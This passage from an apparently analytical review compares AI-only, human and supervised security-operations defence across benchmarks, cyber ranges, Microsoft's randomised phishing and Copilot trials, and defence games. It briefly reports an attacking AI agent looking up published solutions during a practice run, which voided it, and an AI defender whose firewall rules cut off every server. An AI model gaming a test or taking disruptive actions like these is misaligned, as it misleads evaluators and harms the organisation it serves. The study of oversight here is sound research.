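*SIR-Bench* comes closest to a human comparison, but its figures for analysts come from SOC records, not from people who worked on the same cases. Here too, the agent's score depends on the mix of cases. It correctly dismissed 82.7% of harmless alerts about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. The paper gives an overall rate of 73.4%, within the analysts' range of 70–80%, but its results by attack type imply 68.6%, just below that range.

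In *SecRespond*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. Its scores leave out one break-in that it refused to work on. The gap was much wider for GPT-5.5, which scored 70.7% and 36.0%. Models often proposed a correct first step, such as deleting a malicious file, but left stolen passwords unchanged. An analyst reviewing such a plan might notice the omission, or might approve the plan because every step listed was correct. The three AI models that graded the reports were also among the 23 tested.

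Two published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Cyber Defense Benchmark use different measures. Chona and colleagues report that the model flagged 3.8% of malicious events. A company press release, TechIntelPro's *Simbian Publishes World's First Cyber Defense Benchmark*, says that it detected 46% of the evidence per tactic (a stage or goal of an attack) in a later test of 11 models. If one tactic leaves 2 events and another leaves 998, a model that finds only the first 2 has found 0.2% of the events but averages 50% per tactic.

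Every model failed on both occasions. Passing requires at least 50% on every tactic, which Chona and colleagues call the minimum for unsupervised use in a SOC. They don't show that human analysts would pass. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells software to SOCs.

SOC-bench would include human supervisors, but its AI only recommends containment without carrying it out. Its early-detection task also scores each time window (for example, 30 minutes) rather than real-time performance. A slow approval might therefore not lower the score.

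### When the security product acts by itself

Prinos and Brush's test bed most resembles an office network, and it shows how hard it can be to tell who stopped an attack. Two AI agents, one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a smaller Cisco model, chose protective settings in Microsoft Defender XDR. An automated attack tool made by Horizon3.ai, where Prinos and Brush work, then tried to break in.

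Defender XDR also blocks suspicious activity by itself. Settings chosen by the Claude agent accounted for only 30 of 1,624 blocks (1.8%), and those chosen by the Cisco agent for 21 of 3,134 (0.7%). The product's own automation made the rest. Its share ranged from 28.6% to 100% across trials, though the trial with the lowest share had only seven blocks.

That automation also changed during the study. Its blocks rose from 111 to 991 between two baseline runs two days apart, although the agents had chosen no protective settings in either. Researchers who tested automated defence on the first of those days and supervised defence on the second might have credited the analysts with the rise. Alternating automated and supervised runs, and resetting the product between them, would reduce this risk. Prinos and Brush introduced a fuller reset partway through their study but still saw some drift.

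### The same defender in different scenarios

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran AI attackers and AI defenders on the same virtual networks. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, as did the defender in the results below. In the 6-machine and 30-machine networks, the attacker tried to collect "flags", markers planted on the machines. In the company network and the military exercise, the researchers counted how many machines the attacker fully controlled.

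| Scenario | Attacker's result with no defender | Attacker's result with an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| Company network | 6 and 11 of 13 machines in two sessions | 6 of 13 machines |
| Two-organisation military exercise | 3 to 16 machines per session | 0 of 15 machines |

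According to the paper's summary, defenders cut attacker success to 0–55% of the undefended level. That range excludes the weaker set-ups, where defending one machine made little or no difference. The 55% comes from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines in the defended run and 11 in the more successful of two undefended sessions. The other undefended session also ended at 6, although crashes on some machines had limited the attacker. This model defended only once in the company network and once in the military exercise, so chance could explain much of the difference.

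The military exercise has a similar problem. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines, but the defended run lasted under seven hours. A fairer comparison is with the shorter undefended sessions, which lasted about 4 to 11 hours and in which the attacker took 3 to 8 machines. The defender still did better by this comparison, but had a 30-minute head start and administrator passwords for every machine.

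Replacing the defender with a smaller model, alias2-mini, changed the result in one scenario but not the other. In the company network, the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender. In the military exercise, the attacker again took none, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The smaller model had put some of its own protections in the wrong place. Judged on the military exercise alone, the two defenders might seem equally good.

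The defender's success in the 30-machine network was complete, but its firewall rules made every server unreachable, which counts as a failure under a measure that requires services to keep running. An approval step is meant to catch this sort of action, but the study had no supervised arm and so did not test whether a person would have caught it.

### Attackers that adapt

In *SecRespond*, *SIR-Bench* and the Cyber Defense Benchmark, the attack is over before the AI starts work, so the attacker cannot change course as a real one can. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues defended one web server in the six-machine network, the attacker went in through an identical server that had no defender. In the military exercise, after the defender blocked the attacker, the attacker spent about six more hours looking for another way in, without success.

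Adaptation also changes the mix of attacks. In the invented example, a routine attack gets past automation 10% of the time and a novel one 70% of the time, which gives attackers who notice a reason to switch to novel attacks. If they all did, automation's containment rate would fall from 84% to 30%, and supervision's from 78% to 60%. The switch would probably be partial, because novel attacks take more effort to devise. Even so, a test with a fixed mix overstates the relative performance of whichever arrangement has the more serious weakness.

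It is unclear whether an attacker can adapt more easily to a fully automated system or a supervised one. An automated system that responds the same way every time is easier for an attacker to learn, and the attacker may be able to provoke it into shutting down its own organisation's machines. A supervised system depends on a person, whom the attacker can mislead, overload or catch off shift. OpenSec tests one form of deception, misleading evidence, but only against AI.

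A fair test would give the attacker the same amount of time to adapt separately to the supervised system and the automated one, and would report the worst result as well as the average. Testing both systems against an attacker tuned to only one would favour the other.

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that their method will stay difficult as AI improves, because the attacker and the defender improve together. But this also makes scores from different years hard to compare. If the attackers have improved, a defender that stops 60% of attacks one year may be better than one that stopped 80% the year before.

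### Test material the AI has seen before

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the attack or even the answers. *SecRespond* attributes the high scores on its easiest break-in, which used the well-known Log4j software flaw, partly to the models' familiarity with that flaw. This advantage may be fair, since real attackers use well-known flaws and a human analyst would know about Log4j too. The problem is greater if the model has seen the test itself and its solution, because that knowledge won't help with the next attack.

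AI agents can also find answers during the test. In one practice run on a public training network, the attacking AI collected 19 of 27 flags. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues voided the run because the AI had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14 of the flags as legitimate.

Benchmark designers have tried several remedies, each with a drawback:

- The Cyber Defense Benchmark uses public recordings of attacks but changes the times and names. A model might still recognise the sequence of events.
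- *SIR-Bench* generates new cases from a company's private incident records. Its developers plan to publish them, after which later models could train on them.
- Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used unpublished scenarios from a commercial provider for the company network and the military exercise. Other researchers can't easily check those results.

SOC-bench instead bases its network and attack on the ransomware incident at Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. This makes the scenario realistic, but the models' training data may include accounts of the incident.

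Test attacks that appear in an AI's training data can bias the comparison in favour of automation. If the AI has memorised the answers, a human reviewer has no errors to correct and can only cause delay or reject correct answers, so automation looks better than it would on a new attack. Testing both the supervised and automated systems on attacks created after the model's training ended would reduce this bias.

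### From simulation to a real network

A defender that does well in a simulator may do badly elsewhere. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides this gap into two parts: how closely the simulated network resembles a real one, and how well the task, including its scoring, represents the defender's job. Even a perfect copy of a network would still train a bad defender if it included no users trying to work, because the AI could learn to stop attacks by blocking normal traffic.

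Few studies have measured the gap between simulators and real networks. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites transfer experiments with success rates as low as 66% when defenders moved from a simulator to a network running real software. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trains defenders in a simulator, then tests them on virtual machines with both attackers and ordinary users. This requires a translation layer that converts real events into the simplified form the AI was trained on, and the AI's choices into commands. According to the paper, most studies that use such simulators never take this step.

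CAGE's developers originally described a version that would run the same scenarios on virtual machines, but Nyberg and Johnson report that the developers released only the simulator and have stopped work on the virtual-machine version. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation using a defender that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

Virtual machines make a test environment more like a real network, but differences remain. The eight machines in Prinos and Brush's laboratory ran a real commercial product, but no staff used them to browse the web or open documents. The researchers therefore couldn't measure how often a protective setting would interrupt someone's work.

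The differences between a simulator and a real network may not affect people and AI equally. A simulator makes supervision look worse by removing an analyst's local knowledge, such as who is doing maintenance that night. It may also leave out the queue of other alerts and the wait for approval, which makes supervision look better. Researchers cannot tell which effect is larger without testing both supervised and fully automated defence on a working network.

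## Randomised trials with security analysts

Whether a review step helps depends partly on how analysts react to an AI's advice, which a simulator can't show. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides which participants get the AI. If the groups are large enough, they should be about equally skilled, so a difference in results is probably due to the AI. Microsoft has run several such trials on its own products. None includes an arm in which the AI works alone, but Bono's phishing trial gives enough detail to reconstruct one.

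### The phishing-triage trial

Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which closes the emails it judges harmless, gives each one a verdict and a short explanation. Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails under one of three conditions:

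- **Control** (52 analysts): the emails came in random order, with no AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts): the emails the agent had flagged as malicious came first, and analysts saw its verdicts and explanations.
- **Blind** (59 analysts): the emails came in the same order as for the aware group, but nobody mentioned an AI.

Comparing the blind and aware groups separates the benefit of sorting the queue from the benefit of seeing the verdicts.

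The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 to be malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent agreed on all 93. That left no AI mistakes for analysts to catch, so Bono invented some. For example, a malicious email posing as a Microsoft 365 message received a "harmless" verdict, with an explanation taken from a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Some harmless emails received false "malicious" verdicts in a similar way. Every queue contained one planted mistake of each kind:

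| | Agent's verdict: malicious | Agent's verdict: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious email** | 4 | 1 |
| **Harmless email** | 1 | 19 |

The agent's precision and recall in these queues were therefore both 80%, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Bono told the aware group that "malicious" verdicts were 80% reliable and "harmless" verdicts 95% reliable. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. Those who made a genuine effort received $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy.

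All three groups judged all 25 emails, including the ones the product would have closed. Bono then worked out how the product's rule would have performed by combining the aware group's decisions on flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the rest. Nobody in the trial worked with a shortened queue, so the main supervised result is a calculation.

### Faster detection

| | People alone | Supervised agent, no mistakes | Supervised agent, planted mistakes |
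|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Attacks found per analyst minute | 1× | 6.5× | 5.0× |

The last row is based on 11.8% of emails being malicious, as in the original sample. If 20% were malicious, the gains would fall to 4.0 and 3.1 times.

Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue of emails and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Bono's table of reading times is labelled in seconds, but the figures make sense only as minutes. The control group averaged 1.9 per malicious email and 2.4 per harmless one, or about 57 for a queue of 25, and 57 seconds is too short to open and check 25 folders of evidence. If the unit is minutes, a control analyst would need over three and a half hours to read all 93 emails and would find about 9 of the 11 attacks, while an analyst who read only the 11 flagged emails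 would find nearly 10 in about half an hour.

Attacks found per analyst minute is a useful measure for a manager deciding whether to buy the agent, but not for deciding whether to keep the analysts, because it can't be calculated for an agent that works alone and uses no analyst minutes.

The effect on missed attacks is less clear. One of Bono's aims was to check whether recall stays within about 3 percentage points of the level for people working alone. With planted mistakes, it was 9 points lower, or 4 points lower after an adjustment for experience. Bono notes that the difference isn't statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a loss of more than 3 points. It therefore leaves open whether the extra speed reduces protection, though Bono concludes that it doesn't.

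### What wrong verdicts did to the analysts

Because Bono planted mistakes in the verdicts, the trial also shows how often analysts accept a wrong one. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts reach the same wrong conclusion on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who reached the same verdict | Control analysts who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
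| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of analysts who judged the same kind of email without help. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these figures correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but is very unlikely to be zero.

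Wrong "malicious" verdicts had a smaller effect, 6 points, which could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept these verdicts without checking them. The extra time they spent on malicious emails supports that view, but the trial was too small to rule out an effect of more than 20 points.

The tendency to agree with the agent also had a benefit. The aware group correctly dismissed 86% of the emails that the agent had rightly cleared, against 65% in the control group. In a queue of 25 emails, the aware group judged four more harmless emails correctly but missed 0.29 more attacks among the emails the agent cleared. With a missed attack weighted at four points, analysts gained more than they lost by following the agent's "harmless" verdicts.

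Following all of them may even have been sensible. Of 100 emails that the agent clears, 5 are malicious and 95 are harmless. An analyst as accurate as the control group would suspect about 4 of the 5 and 33 of the 95, so only about one suspicion in nine would be right. Overruling the agent on every suspicion would gain about 17 points and lose 33. It would raise the analyst's score only if a missed attack lost more than about eight times as many points as a false alarm. An analyst trying to maximise points in this trial could therefore reasonably have accepted a wrong verdict, even though doing so may look like automation bias.

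Smaller studies suggest that people's reactions also depend on how the AI presents its advice. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged alerts with four styles of AI explanation. They were right 65% of the time when the AI showed only its confidence, 71% when it gave a short written reason, and 82% when it gave both. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. Each person judged only four alerts per style. The paper also doesn't report how accurate the AI's recommendations were, so readers can't tell whether the participants were more accurate than the AI.

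*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 master's students read reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. The students tended to disagree with a recommendation, rather than defer to it, when its label attributed it to an AI instead of a human expert. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bono's result because, unlike Bono's aware group, these participants were students assessing vulnerabilities.

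### Reconstructing the AI-only arm

Bono's method of calculating the supervised result can also show how the agent would have done alone. The only change is to leave out the analysts' decisions.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 1.00. Analysts who reviewed its flags rejected 12% of the real attacks, which lowered recall to 0.88 and F1 to 0.93. Precision stayed at 1.00 because the agent had flagged only real attacks, so the analysts could not raise a false alarm. The trial's best-known accuracy result is an F1 of 0.93 against 0.53, but the agent scored 1.00 without any analysts.

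The queues with planted mistakes are a better test, since the analysts had something to correct. In each queue the agent flags five emails, of which four are real attacks. Using the confirmation rates in the table above:

- Analysts confirm 88% of the four real attacks, or 3.52. Recall falls from 4 / 5 = 0.80 to 3.52 / 5 = 0.70.
- Analysts confirm the one false alarm 54% of the time. Precision rises from 4 / 5 = 0.80 to 3.52 / (3.52 + 0.54) = 0.87. Bono's figure of 0.88 is probably an average of each analyst's own precision, which gives a slightly higher result.

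F1 is 0.80 for the agent alone and 0.77 with review. The same rates can be applied to other ways of dividing the work. This table shows the average result for one queue of five attacks and 20 harmless emails, scored with the trial's points system.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | Points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 4.1 | 7.1 | 0.82 | 29.3 |
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 35.0 |
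| Analysts review only the flagged emails | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 33.5 |
| Analysts see the verdicts and decide on every email | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.81 | 33.0 |
| Agent's flags stand; analysts check the emails it cleared | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 34.5 |

The agent alone scores highest. People alone reach 0.82 here, slightly above the 0.79 that Bono reports, but at either figure they score well below the agent because they raise seven times as many false alarms.

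For the product's own rule (third row), review adds 0.48 missed attacks per queue and removes 0.46 false alarms. It is worthwhile only if a missed attack is no worse than about one false alarm, which is hard to imagine for phishing. The estimate is uncertain, but not by enough to make review worthwhile at the trial's 4:1 weighting. To break even at that weighting, analysts would have had to reject about 60% of the wrong flags, instead of 46%, and confirm about 96% of the right ones.

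The last row shows the add-only arrangement (the OR rule), which catches 0.54 more attacks per queue than the agent alone but raises 2.7 more false alarms. Before counting reading time, it is better if a missed attack does more harm than about five false alarms. Checking the 20 cleared emails in each queue would take about 36 minutes, or more than an hour for each extra attack found.

Bono instead argues from the same data that showing analysts the emails the agent judged harmless has little benefit, because they mostly agree with those verdicts. On this view, closing the emails, as the product does, is right. The reading time supports this. But the aware group caught more than half of the attacks that the agent had cleared, and the control group caught 83% of them. An organisation that needed a second check could show analysts the email first and the verdict afterwards, though the control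 group's results suggest that this would produce many more false alarms.

### How a less precise agent would change the result

The comparison favours the agent partly because 80% of its flags were correct. With a less precise agent, analysts would remove more false alarms for each real attack they wrongly rejected. If the analysts' confirmation rates stayed the same, having them review flagged emails would earn more points than the agent alone once more than about half of the flags were false.

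Review also becomes more worthwhile when attacks are rarer, as in Aljumaily and colleagues' model. In the trial's queues, the agent caught 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless emails. With those rates fixed, the break-even cost of a missed attack would change as follows:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision | Review pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (trial queues) | 80% | 1 false alarm |
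| 11.8% (original sample) | 68% | 1.8 false alarms |
| 5% | 46% | 4.6 false alarms |
| 1% | 14% | 24 false alarms |

A high share of reported emails are attacks because an employee has already found each one suspicious. Network alerts are much further down this table, since perhaps one in thousands is an attack, so the phishing result does not apply to them.

### Weaknesses of the phishing data

Eleven malicious emails are too few to show that the agent is perfect. An agent with a true recall of 72% would catch all 11 about once in 40 tries. The result with planted mistakes is therefore more informative than the perfect score, especially because it is closer to Microsoft's internal figures.

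The planted mistakes are also artificial, because Bono created the missed attacks from emails that the agent had judged correctly. The agent's real misses would probably be harder for people to spot too. Unaided analysts would then miss more than 17% of them, and checking the cleared emails would be less useful than the reconstruction suggests.

Analysts worked from static files: screenshots, the text of the email, lists of links and cleaned attachments. In a real SOC they could ask the recipient whether the message was expected, or check who else had received it. This might let them correct more of the agent's mistakes. The analysts also only gave verdicts, so the trial can't show how they would treat a request to disable an account or isolate a computer.

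Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40% (three from the aware group, six from the blind group and four from the control group) and reports that this didn't change the overall findings. Excluding people because of their results makes the human work look somewhat better than it was, since a SOC can't remove its worst shifts from the record. Bono's employer also sells the agent, which is a reason for an independent repeat of the trial. The published figures, though, are less favourable to human review than the paper's summary.

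### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a trial of Dropzone AI's investigation agent. The alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to work with the agent or with ordinary security tools. Each participant investigated two alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins.

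The accuracy figures below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), which counts an answer as correct if the analyst recognised whether the case needed further action. The times come from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage alert: correct | 68% | 97% |
| Cloud storage alert: average time | 105 min | 58 min |
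| Failed-login alert: correct | 63% | 85% |
| Failed-login alert: average time | 78 min | 30 min |

The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain, because Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy rates of 86% and 81% for the group without the agent. Those figures would reduce the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. Both accounts give the same time savings.

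Two alerts are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The study also had no AI-only arm, so it can't show what the analysts added. If the agent reached the same conclusion about the failed logins for every analyst, either 15% of them changed a correct answer to a wrong one or 85% corrected a wrong one.

Virtualization Review interprets the two groups' similar confidence ratings as a sign that analysts did not rely too heavily on the agent. Confidence is a poor test of over-reliance, since an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict may feel as sure as one who has checked a correct verdict. Planting mistakes, as Bono did, is a better test.

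Accounts of the vendor's role also differ. Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said when it announced the results that the company supported the project but had no influence on the content.

### The Security Copilot trials and their successors

Microsoft's earlier trials tested assistants that answered questions and wrote summaries at a person's request. Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested Security Copilot on 149 novices in October 2023 and on 147 professionals over the following winter (*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, 2024). Participants investigated a ransomware attack and an email fraud. Bono and Xu asked IT administrators to do tasks such as finding out why a user could not sign in (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, 2024). In a later trial of a more specialised agent, Bono, Cheng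 and Lozano asked administrators to improve the rules that control who can sign in and from where (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, 2025).

| Trial | Participants | Accuracy gain with AI | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 149 | 35% | 26% |
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 147 | 7% | 23% |
| Bono and Xu, IT administrators | 181 | 35% | 30% |
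| Bono and colleagues, identity administrators | 162 | 48% | 43% |

The 2024 results are mainly of historical interest because the AI models used are now several generations old. They still show how much the choice of participants matters, since the accuracy gain was five times as large for novices as for professionals.

Professionals finished most tasks faster with Copilot but took 26% longer to choose a response to the attack, the task closest to containment. The delay is probably because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and this was the shortest task.

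*Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) reports the novices' accuracy gain as 44%. The white paper's figure of 35% followed a change in the rules for excluding participants, which may account for much of the difference. Participants' own impressions were even less reliable. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but they finished only 5 minutes sooner than the control group.

All four comparisons test people with the AI against people without it. But Bono and Xu let everyone use other tools, and 25% of their control group reported using an AI such as ChatGPT. The gain they measured is therefore the benefit of adding Copilot to whatever people already used.

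In some trials, the researchers could easily have scored the AI on its own. Copilot users in Edelman and colleagues' trial could paste its incident summary straight into their answers, and the researchers counted how many of 15 key facts each answer contained. Professionals with Copilot averaged 7.0 facts, and those without it averaged 4.7. Scoring Copilot's own summary the same way would have shown whether the professionals improved it or left facts out, although the automatic grader did not check for false statements. Bono and colleagues graded one task with the method Microsoft uses to evaluate the agent in live operation. Administrators with the agent averaged 0.60 out of 1, but the paper gives no score for the agent alone.

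A Google study did test AI working alone, but on writing rather than on decisions about attacks. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise 50 real incidents from the analysts' notes. Google's analysts preferred the original human summary to the AI's in 61% of 211 comparisons, and found factual errors in 42% of the AI's versions. When analysts edited the AI's draft, reviewers preferred the edited version in 77% of cases and the human summary in 11%. Edited AI drafts therefore ranked first, human summaries second and unedited AI summaries last. In the phishing reconstruction, by contrast, AI alone did better than people alone. The tasks and models differ, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was already an older model when the Google study appeared.

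## Experiments with human and automated defenders on the same task

Microsoft gave analysts an AI in its trials but never scored the AI working alone. A few other experiments gave people and automated systems the same or nearly the same task. These experiments can show which did better, but almost none had a person supervising the AI.

### A 40-round defence game

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) uses a game played on a map of a small cloud system. The map has six nodes, each a weak point with some data behind it, and lines that show how an attacker could move between them. In each of 40 rounds, the defender picks one node to guard and the attacker picks one to attack. The attacker succeeds only if the defender is guarding a different node. The score is the share of all the data that stays safe, averaged over the rounds.

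The attacker was a deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. It played against four kinds of defender:

| Defender | Information available | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People, rewards only | Table of payoffs, the attacker's past moves and their own results | 40 people |
| People with a forecast | The same, plus estimated probabilities for the attacker's next step | 40 people |
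| DQN program | Its own results | 40 runs |
| Forecasting DQN program | Its own results, plus the same kind of forecast | 40 runs |

The participants were online workers who said they were employed in software or IT services. They spent about 9 to 12 seconds on each round and earned $3 to $5.

People with the forecast scored 0.859 on average, losing 14.1% of the data per round, and people without it scored 0.853, losing 14.7% (p = 0.33). The 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.006 to 0.019, so the forecast's effect might be anywhere from increasing losses by about 4% to cutting them by about 13%.

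The study covers people alone, people with extra information and AI alone. The forecast did not recommend actions, and the people chose every node themselves. The study does not cover people supervising an AI, with the power to approve or stop its actions.

### Why every defender scores well

The attacker can compromise only one node per round, so even a defender who always guesses wrong keeps the data on the other five. The lowest possible score is:

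floor = 1 − (data on the largest node / all data)

Suppose the nodes hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units of data, 36 in total. The floor is then 1 − 10/36 = 0.72. The next table uses these invented values to show what three simple defenders would score on average against two extreme attackers.

| Defender | Attacker picks a node at random | Attacker always picks the largest node |
|---|---|---|
| Guards nothing | 0.83 | 0.72 |
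| Guards a random node | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Always guards the largest node | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Against the random attacker, the best possible defender does only 0.02 better than one who picks at random. There is no pattern to learn, so the most a defender can do is guard the node with the most data. Against the predictable attacker, the gap is 0.23, so differences in skill can show up much more clearly.

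The attacker in the experiment was a program that chose its moves at random 90% of the time in the first round and gradually less often after that, down to about 5%. An average of 66% of its moves over the first ten rounds were random, so those rounds provide little evidence of how well anyone defends.

A defender who guards random nodes scores 0.861 against a random attacker, whatever the nodes hold. Both human averages are slightly lower, but the attacker people faced became harder to defend against once it began to learn, so their scores don't mean they were guessing.

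### When the lead changes

The order of the four defenders depended on the stage of the game:

| Rounds | Attacker's moves that were random | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 66% | People |
| 11–20 | 32% | Programs |
| 21–30 | 16% | People |
| 31–40 | 8% | People |

In the last ten rounds, people with the forecast did best, followed by people without it, then the forecasting program, then the ordinary DQN program. A researcher who stopped the game after round 20 might have reported that the trend favoured the programs.

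Aref and colleagues' schedule implies only about 12 random attacks in 40 rounds, more than half of them in the first ten. This suggests that, contrary to their claim, rounds with a largely random attacker do not dominate the 40-round average. However, the attacker's deliberate moves may also have been poor early on, because it was still learning.

The programs were also handicapped because they followed the same schedule of random choices as the attacker. They were mostly picking at random in the first ten rounds, when people led. Even by round 40 they had very little experience. In a longer simulation without people, Aref and colleagues trained the same kinds of program for 1,000 steps before measuring them. An organisation would not deploy a defender after 40 rounds of practice, so people's lead in the late rounds is weak evidence of how they compare with well-trained AI.

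Rankings can also change sharply over a longer contest. In June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in an invitation-only contest for about 180 teams from technology companies, who solved security puzzles instead of defending a network. Claude solved 13 of the 30 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. The choice of deadline could also affect the result of Canale's containment trial, because automation may lead at a short deadline and human review at a long one.

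### Forty people and forty runs

The gaps between people and programs in the last stage were small, and Aref and colleagues deliberately ran no significance test on them. The spread in the 40 people's scores shows how much defenders like them vary, whereas the 40 runs came from the same two programs started with different random numbers ("seeds"), so their spread shows only how much luck affects each program.

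Each run of a program took less than a tenth of a second, so the researchers could have added 4,000 runs in about six minutes. The extra runs would have given an almost exact estimate of that program's average score, but no information about other programs or other networks. A statistical test that counted each run as a separate defender could therefore make a trivial difference in scores look conclusive.

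The two human groups can be compared with each other, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Participants chose which version of the game to join, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also had only 40 people per group, which gave it less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than 0.63 standard deviations (d = 0.63), or roughly 0.018 on this score. A difference of 0.018 is nearly the whole gap between the best defender and a random one in the invented example with a random attacker. Detecting an effect of d = 0.3 with the same 80% chance would take about 175 people per group.

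Despite the small sample, people were clearly more likely to pick the same node again after a successful defence than after a failure, while the programs showed no such pattern. After a success, people repeated their choice 36% of the time with the forecast and 27% without it. After a failure, they did so 13% of the time with the forecast and 8% without it. Random choice would give 17%.

Aref and colleagues suggest that people may dislike losses more than they value equal gains, but they note that a simple habit of repeating what works would produce the same behaviour. The habit may also be sensible, since a failure means the attacker has just gone elsewhere, though an attacker who noticed it could exploit it.

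### The Carnegie Mellon defence game

In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) of Carnegie Mellon University built a game that is closer to an analyst's work. Players use a web page to defend a seven-machine network adapted from the CAGE competitions. At each step, they can monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove an attacker or restore a machine.

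The 120 online participants each played seven games of 25 steps. Each participant was randomly assigned to face either B-line, the script that heads straight for the main server, or Meander, the one that tries to take over every machine on the way.

| | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Average points lost per game | 56 | 35 |
| Points lost by a defender who does nothing | 160 | 100 |
| Share of the possible loss | 35% | 35% |
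| Disruptions of the main server per game | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps to recover the server | 2.8 | 1.3 |

People lost more points and suffered more disruptions against B-line, and Prebot and colleagues conclude that it was harder to stop, at least at first. But people prevented 65% of the possible loss against both attackers, so much of the difference in points reflects how much damage each scripted attacker does when nobody resists.

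Losses fell over the seven games only for people who faced B-line. Prebot and colleagues attribute this to B-line's predictable route, though they acknowledge that these players also had more room to improve. People who acted before an attack reached a machine lost fewer points than those who mainly watched.

Only 12 of the 120 participants had more than five years of experience in network operations and security plus a related master's degree. Participants with a stronger security background did slightly worse, apparently because they spent too many turns analysing machines. Careful analysis is usually useful in a security operations centre, but in this game it uses up a turn without stopping the attacker. Professionals might therefore do worse in such a game than in their jobs.

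That experiment had no AI defender, but Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024) compared its participants with a cognitive model, a program designed to make decisions as people do, in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*. The model stores each situation, its action and the result, then chooses the action that worked best in similar situations. The researchers simulated 40 defenders, which played 2,000 games each, whereas each person played seven.

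Both the people and the model lost more points to B-line than to Meander at first, and both improved more against B-line. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the model behaves like a person, although people learned in fewer games. The resemblance is weak evidence because a defender can lose 160 points to B-line and only 100 to Meander, so almost any defender that learns would start worse against B-line and have more room to improve. Du and colleagues compared the shapes of the average learning curves without a formal test. The experiment also didn't include a judge who tried to tell people and programs apart, as a Turing test would.

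The model is also meant to imitate people, not outperform them, so even a perfect match would show only that it defends about as well as online participants with little security experience.

In later work by the same group, Du and other researchers evaluated cognitive agents as partners for people in *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams* (listed in the laboratory's newsletter, DDMLab, 2025). Teamwork is closer to supervised defence than separate games are, but a teammate may do its own share of the work without anyone overseeing it.

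### AI teams in student defence contests

In US collegiate cyber defence competitions, student teams keep a network's services running while a "red team" of security professionals tries to break in. AI teams have taken part in at least three of these competitions. Anthropic describes two from 2025, and The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes a third.

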